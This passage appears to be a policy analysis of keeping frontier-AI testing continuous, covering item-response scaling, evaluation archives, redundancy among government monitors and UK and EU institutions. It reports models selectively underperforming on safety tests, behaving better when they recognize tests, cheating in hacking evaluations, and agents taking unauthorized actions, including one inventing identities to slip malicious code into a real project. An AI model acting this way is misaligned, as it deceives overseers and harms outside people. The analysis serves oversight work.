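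The method can't bridge a gap unless the results from before and after it share some tasks or models. Adding the same number to every θ and every δ leaves θ − δ, and therefore every prediction, unchanged. Without any overlap, an office could shift all the new scores up or down by any amount without contradicting the data. This is the same problem as with the two indices of 120 and 88.

Epoch AI's capabilities index uses a similar formula for whole benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) expresses a model's score as σ(α(C − D)), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how steeply scores rise with capability. The data covered 179 models and 38 benchmarks but included only 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Models tested on more than one benchmark linked the benchmarks to each other despite the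 missing scores.

With the extra term, the scale can be stretched as well as shifted, so it needs two fixed points. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and requires at least four benchmark scores for each model. It recalculates everything when new data arrive, which can slightly change older models' scores, so anyone citing the index should record the date.

A single score for each model also hides differences between its skills. Ho and colleagues found that several Claude models did better than predicted at coding and worse on a benchmark that involves images. A model's hacking ability could jump while its general score barely changed, which is why both CAISI and Epoch calculate separate hacking scales.

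*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) found the same limitation in eight safety benchmarks. A single factor explained only 47% of the variation between models, while three explained 77%. The data also contradicted the assumption in CAISI's formula that every task separates strong models from weak ones equally sharply. The benchmarks differed from CAISI's, however, and CAISI reports that its simple version predicts results well.

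Another weakness is that CAISI had only 35 models. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, ran simulations under 18,000 sets of conditions. They found that the fitting methods that can handle large benchmarks sometimes ranked models unreliably when there were few models or when the models' abilities were unusually distributed. A gap of 460 points is probably real, but a gap of 50 between two models would be much less certain.

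Item response theory can also help catch models that behave differently under test. It flags unlikely patterns of answers, such as failing easy questions while passing hard ones. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues instructed models to be as cautious as possible during a safety test, in some cases only on certain questions. With the threshold set to falsely flag 10% of ordinary models, the method caught at least 80% of the models that changed their behavior selectively. A model that is equally cautious on every question produces no such pattern, so testers can detect it only by comparing its score with an earlier one. The models in this experiment were following simple instructions, and a model that deliberately hid its behavior might be harder to catch.

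### What to store for a successor

Most offices already produce the data a successor would need, but many throw it away after calculating an average. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluators should release the results for every question, and offers a shared format for doing so. Its public archive, OpenEval, holds more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models. A government can't publish its most dangerous tests in this way, but it can store them securely in the same format. The minimum would be:

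- **Tasks:** every task with its answer key, the exact text given to the model, and a note of which tasks are anchors. For tasks with a time estimate, the archive should show whether a human expert actually did the task or only guessed how long it would take.
- **Working software:** the test environments, the tools given to the model and the scoring code, packaged so that they still run on a new computer.
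- **Conditions of each run:** the date, the exact version of the model, its settings, the token budget, the number of attempts, internet access, and whether safeguards were on.
- **Responses and scores:** what the model did on each attempt and how the testers scored it, including failed and interrupted runs.
- **Reference models:** copies of several open-weight models of different strengths, and written agreements on access to retired closed ones.
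- **Calculations:** the code that turns scores into a scale, the fixed points of that scale, dated copies of all published figures, and a list of corrections. METR, for example, corrected a statistical mistake in its time horizons in March 2026 and lists the correction on its page.

An administration may close an office before its staff can assemble all this, so they should update the archive after every evaluation. They should also keep a second copy outside the parent department, with the dangerous parts encrypted.

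A successor would first run the stored reference models through the stored tests. If the scores matched the old ones within the expected error, it could test the newest models and continue the series. If they didn't, it would know that something in its setup had changed, and could use the differences across several models to adjust the new results. Then it could add harder tasks, running the old and new sets side by side until enough models had been tested on both.

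## Monitoring by several governments at once

A good archive helps a successor resume testing after an interruption, but if another government has kept testing in the meantime, there may be no gap to fill.

### How much extra monitors reduce the risk

Suppose each monitor has a probability p of stopping in any given year. If these interruptions are independent, so that a budget fight in Washington doesn't make an interruption in London or Brussels more likely, the probability that all n monitors stop in the same year is pⁿ. With three monitors and p at 30%, all three would stop in 2.7% of years.

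In practice, some causes would stop every monitor at once. If such common causes make up a share β of each monitor's risk, the probability that all of them stop is about

βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ.

The first term is the probability of a common cause, and the second is the probability that all n monitors stop in the same year for separate reasons. With p at 30%, β at 20% and three monitors, the first term is 6% and the second is 1.4%. The total is about 7.4%, almost three times the risk if interruptions were independent.

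| Monitors | β = 0 | β = 10% | β = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 10.3% | 11.8% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 5.0% | 7.4% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 3.1% | 6.1% |

These inputs are illustrative, because governments have been testing frontier models for only about three years, which is too short a time to estimate either p or β. But whatever the inputs, adding monitors can't reduce the risk below βp. In the table, three monitors with a β of 10% leave less risk than five with a β of 20%.

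The formula also treats any monitor still operating as a full replacement for the others. With three independent monitors, at least one would stop in about 66% of years, so the others would often have to take over its work. They could do so only if they had access to the same models.

### Carbon dioxide stations

Charles David Keeling began measuring carbon dioxide on the Hawaiian volcano Mauna Loa in 1958. Funding cuts stopped the measurements for about three months in 1964. In November 2022 the volcano erupted and lava cut off the observatory's road and power, so scientists moved the work to a neighboring volcano within about two weeks.

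Today, even a long interruption at Mauna Loa would not hide the global rise in carbon dioxide. Two American institutions, the Scripps Institution of Oceanography and NOAA, measure there separately. Australia has taken measurements in Tasmania and Canada in the Arctic since the mid-1970s, and many other countries contribute to a World Meteorological Organization program. Carbon dioxide spreads through the whole atmosphere, so distant stations record nearly the same long-term rise. Japan's weather agency runs the program's data center, so an American administration could not take the collected results offline.

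This network also has a shared weakness, because most stations calibrate their instruments with reference gases that trace back to a NOAA laboratory in Colorado. Trump's budget for fiscal 2026 proposed eliminating NOAA's research office, which runs that laboratory, but Congress kept funding the office. If the laboratory closed, the stations could keep measuring, but small calibration differences between their instruments would become harder to detect. Scripps maintains its own calibration scale, which offers a partial backup.

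The network's greatest advantage is that staff at a station in Tasmania can sample the air without anyone's permission. Governments can't reproduce this for AI, because a British tester needs an American company's permission to examine an unreleased model.

### What Britain published while CAISI was mostly silent

UK AISI had studied more than 30 frontier systems by the end of 2025, according to its first trends report. UK AISI kept publishing after officials told CAISI to stop in June 2026. Its blog lists 18 posts from mid-June to late October. Many concern software tools or partnerships, but at least three evaluate named models. One, from September, reported that in simulations OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made unauthorized attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Such attacks tamper with code that other programs depend on.

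UK AISI and CAISI published their joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, a week after Moonshot released the model. It describes two tests. The first, ExploitBench, gives a model a known flaw in the software that Chrome uses to run web pages' code, and the model has to turn it into a working attack. The benchmark covers 41 such flaws and gives credit for intermediate steps, such as making the software crash. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at hacking. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome, while the most capable models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

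The second test was a simulated company network called The Last Ones, with about 20 machines. An attack on it takes 32 steps, which would occupy a human expert for roughly 20 hours. The results were:

| Model | Average steps completed | Full attacks in 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | Not given |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 |
| Most capable US models | 28.5 | 6 and 7 |

The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. The network had no defenders, its designers had built a route through it, and the test did not penalize models for setting off alarms. UK AISI and CAISI therefore concluded only that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once someone had given it access.

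UK AISI had used the same network before, so readers could also see how fast models were changing. In April, it had reported an average of 22 steps for Mythos Preview and 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. The best models had thus gained more than six steps in about three months. Kimi K3 roughly matched Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February, so it was about five months behind on this one network.

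The assessment was preliminary because Moonshot had not yet released Kimi K3's weights, and the way it hosted the model limited which tests the two bodies could run. AISI said it would test Kimi K3 on the same basis as other open-weight models once the weights were public, but its blog listed no such follow-up by late October. The suspension of its riskiest hacking tests that summer may explain this.

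On 1 December, UK AISI published its results for OpenAI's models on Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the network had passed a security design review and its builders had not planted a route through it, which removes one of the main weaknesses of The Last Ones. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts without human help. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. The model's safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

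*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience immediately. American hospitals and companies could use the same findings. CAISI may have tested the model too, but Americans had to rely on a foreign government for a public account of an American model's hacking ability.

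UK AISI also affects models before their release. Transformer noted in July that OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. That comparison may understate CAISI's work, since companies don't have to credit every tester and some of CAISI's findings may be secret.

### UK AISI's dependence on ministers

UK AISI has no basis in statute, so ministers can change its name, subject and department by announcement. Since the start of 2025 they have changed all three. It became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, according to a note on AISI's *Fourth progress report*. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said it would concentrate on serious security risks and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. He narrowed its subject without a vote in Parliament, while its testing continued.

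Andy Burnham moved UK AISI to the Cabinet Office, at the center of government, soon after becoming prime minister in July 2026. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) announced the move and the division of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's work among other departments. UK AISI's website still named the old department in December. The institute's leadership already had close ties to the security services. Transformer reported that the institute's interim director, appointed in September 2025, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency.

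Moving closer to the prime minister has so far made UK AISI more prominent. On 30 November, Burnham asked it to publish its letter briefing him on growing AI risks. But a prime minister could also ask it to keep such a letter private, and no British law would stop him. Its record of publishing depends on custom and on the preferences of the ministers it has had.

The institute has also had to interrupt its own work. In 122 test runs from 25 to 28 July, it recorded 19 unauthorized actions by AI agents, 17 by agents using Mythos 5 and two by agents using GPT-5.6 Sol, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). In the worst case, an agent tried to put malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented identities and tried to persuade a maintainer to approve the code. The attempt failed, and the institute found no harm outside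 the test.

### Whether US restrictions affected British testing

On 8 July the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that UK AISI was receiving recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. But the companies' consent may not be enough if the US government objects.

Britain had learned this in June, when the US Commerce Department cut off foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Cut off from the world's most powerful AI, Britain leans on Trump* (Ingham, 2026) reported that the British government had no right to an exemption and had to lobby the White House for one. Two weeks later, the department let Anthropic supply Mythos to some "trusted" American firms first, as the South China Morning Post (2026) reported in *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks*. Press accounts don't show whether UK AISI lost its access in those weeks,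 but it was testing Mythos 5 by 25 July.

In a report that July, a parliamentary committee concluded that foreign powers could take away British scientists' access to AI "at a whim", in the words of Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’* (2026).

The evidence of an effect on testing is stronger for September. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that UK AISI would not get to test the two companies' new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one. On 11 October, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) cited The Telegraph's report that the White House was reversing a decision to block British officials from testing advanced American models. If The Telegraph was right, the White House was responsible for at least some of the refusals,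 which the September coverage had presented as the companies' choice.

Some British testing continued despite the restriction. UK AISI published its simulations with GPT-6 Astra on 28 September, perhaps using access it already had, and by December it had tested GPT-6.2 Astra with the safeguards off, which normally requires the developer's help. Still, three interruptions overlapped for part of September. CAISI was not publishing regular reports on models, UK AISI had suspended its riskiest hacking tests, and UK AISI reportedly could not get the newest American models. The suspension was unrelated to the US government, but the same US administration apparently caused the other two interruptions, which is a reason not to assume that β is small.

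### Proposals for a British law

Two parliamentary committees called for legislation that autumn. On 14 September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights asked for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). The committee was mainly concerned with discrimination, privacy and people's ability to get redress, so the bill it wants might do little for the testing of frontier models.

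In the second report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee dealt directly with UK AISI and pointed out that the institute is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release or disclosure of incidents, and it does not settle what happens when the institute and a company disagree about a model's safety. The committee listed ten gaps in British law, including the lack of statutory powers of access, compulsory incident reporting and a power to halt a model's deployment.

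Giving those powers to UK AISI might damage the cooperation it relies on. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues that becoming a regulator would threaten UK AISI's standing as a trusted, independent technical body. Companies may speak more freely to a tester that can't fine them. Parliament could avoid the problem by giving a separate regulator the power to demand access and letting UK AISI do the testing.

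A statute would protect the institute better against British ministers than against the US government. Parliament could set the institute's duties, require it to publish and give its director a fixed term. It could also make the institute's access to a model a condition of selling that model in Britain. But the committee acknowledged that most of the leading developers are based in the United States and China, beyond British jurisdiction. If the US government forbade a company to share a model, the company might choose not to sell it in Britain.

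A bill is not imminent. Narayan declined to rule one out in the summer, but by 2 December the government had decided to seek international agreement before introducing a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

### The Manchester Compact

Burnham proposed the agreement, which he calls the Manchester Compact, on 30 November. Britain will hold the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies that includes both the United States and China, in 2027. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims:

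- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and intervene.
- Governments and the public learn about the risks, and developers report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

UK AISI is to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Burnham also offered the institute's expertise to other countries.

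The second and third aims are the most relevant to monitoring. If Washington accepted that independent experts should be able to check developers, a later administration would find it harder to justify blocking British testers. But the announcement puts the duty of openness on developers and doesn't commit governments to publish their own test results, so the administration could endorse all four aims and still keep CAISI from publishing its results. G20 agreements are also not legally binding, and members reach them by consensus, so they tend to leave out whatever any large member dislikes.

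The offer of British expertise could make monitoring more fragile. A government that can ask UK AISI for an evaluation has less reason to build its own testing team. More countries would then receive findings, but the number of independent monitors would stay the same, and all those countries would stop receiving findings if UK AISI stopped testing.

### European and international bodies

Several other public bodies follow frontier AI, but they do very different work.

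| Body | Who pays | Who appoints | Tests or reviews | How often it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | UK government | UK government | Tests models | Most months, without fixed dates |
| European AI Office | EU budget | European Commission | May test models under the AI Act | No required schedule for test results |
| EU scientific panel | EU budget | European Commission | Advises the Office; members may help with tests | No schedule in the AI Act |
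| International network of testing institutes | Each member pays for its own work | Each government sends its own institute | Joint test exercises, mainly to compare methods | After exercises and meetings |
| International AI Safety Report | Mainly the UK government | Britain chose the chair; governments nominate advisers | Reviews research | Yearly, with shorter updates |
| UN scientific panel | The UN, largely from existing resources | General Assembly, from the secretary-general's list | Reviews research | Yearly |

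The European AI Office is the best candidate to be a second full monitor because it has a legal right to demand access. It also runs on a different political calendar. The present Commission's term lasts until late 2029, and a change of government in one member state can't replace it. The EU sets its spending limits for seven years at a time, and the current limits run through 2027.

The scientific panel lets outsiders start an inquiry. The Commission chooses up to 60 independent experts, who may not take instructions from anyone and must publish their interests. If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, it can send the AI Office a "qualified alert". The Office can then demand information from the developer or evaluate the model. But the Commission decides whether to act on the alert, and the AI Act doesn't require it to publish the results or the Office to publish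 incident reports.

The network of testing institutes began in November 2024 with ten members, including the United States, Britain, the European Commission, Japan, Kenya and Singapore. It dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025 and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In their third joint exercise, in July 2025, members tested how to evaluate AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats. They met in Seoul a year later to continue work on common practice.

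The network does not replace a member that stops reporting, because it has no testers of its own to send to a developer. Its exercises do improve testing methods, which could make it easier for one member to take over from another, since a British result can continue an American series only if both bodies test in comparable ways. UK AISI signed an agreement with Australia's institute in May 2026 and issued a joint statement with Germany in June. These may eventually help other countries develop testing teams strong enough to serve as backups.

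The International AI Safety Report and the UN panel rely on other people's published research. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has chaired the Safety Report since Britain commissioned it in 2023. The second edition appeared in February 2026 without the backing of the United States. The General Assembly appointed the UN panel's 40 members the same month by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. They serve three-year terms in a personal capacity.

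The UN's panel is the best protected of these bodies against political change at home, because it would be hard for any one government to dismiss its experts. But the panel has no right to examine models, and it does not cover military AI. If testing bodies stopped publishing, the panel and the Safety Report could report the gap but could not supply the missing results. In the formula for redundancy, n should include only bodies that test models themselves. At present, these are CAISI, UK AISI, and the AI Office to the extent that it uses its powers.

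### What could stop several monitors together

The US government is the most serious common cause of interruptions, because it can order its own center to stop publishing and restrict other governments' access to American models. Europe's legal powers may not prevent it from losing access. A developer facing an American ban on sharing a model and a European demand for access could keep the model out of the European market. The AI Act would then probably not apply to the model, even if people elsewhere were using it or the developer was using it internally.

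Developers could have the same effect without any government's involvement. An accident during testing might persuade a company to withdraw from all outside tests at once. UK AISI's incident in July did not lead to such a withdrawal, as far as the public record shows.

Dependence on Britain is another weak point. UK AISI tests models, coordinates the international network, provides the Safety Report's secretariat and helps fund METR. A British government that wanted to save money could weaken all four with one decision. Sharing the cost of the secretariat among several countries would cheaply reduce that risk.

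Governments may also agree on secrecy. Allies that exchange intelligence usually need the originating country's permission to release it. If the United States classified results on a certain kind of hacking, Britain might have to withhold the parts of its own report that drew on American material. Results that UK AISI obtained separately would be easier to publish.

Some problems could distort several governments' results at once without stopping publication. Many testers use UK AISI's Inspect software, and an undetected fault in it could skew all their scores in the same direction. A model that recognizes common tests and behaves better during them could also mislead several governments. In July, UK AISI found models cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. Agreement between monitors is therefore weaker evidence if they used the same tools, just as carbon dioxide stations could agree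 on a wrong reading if they shared a faulty reference gas. Monitors should share some tasks so that they can compare results, and design others separately.

Neither a government nor a developer can take back open-weight models that a monitor has already stored. For closed models, governments could include protections in their agreements with one another. For example, two testing bodies could agree that each will keep a full copy of their joint results, and that either may publish a summary after 30 days unless the other objects in writing and gives a specific security reason.
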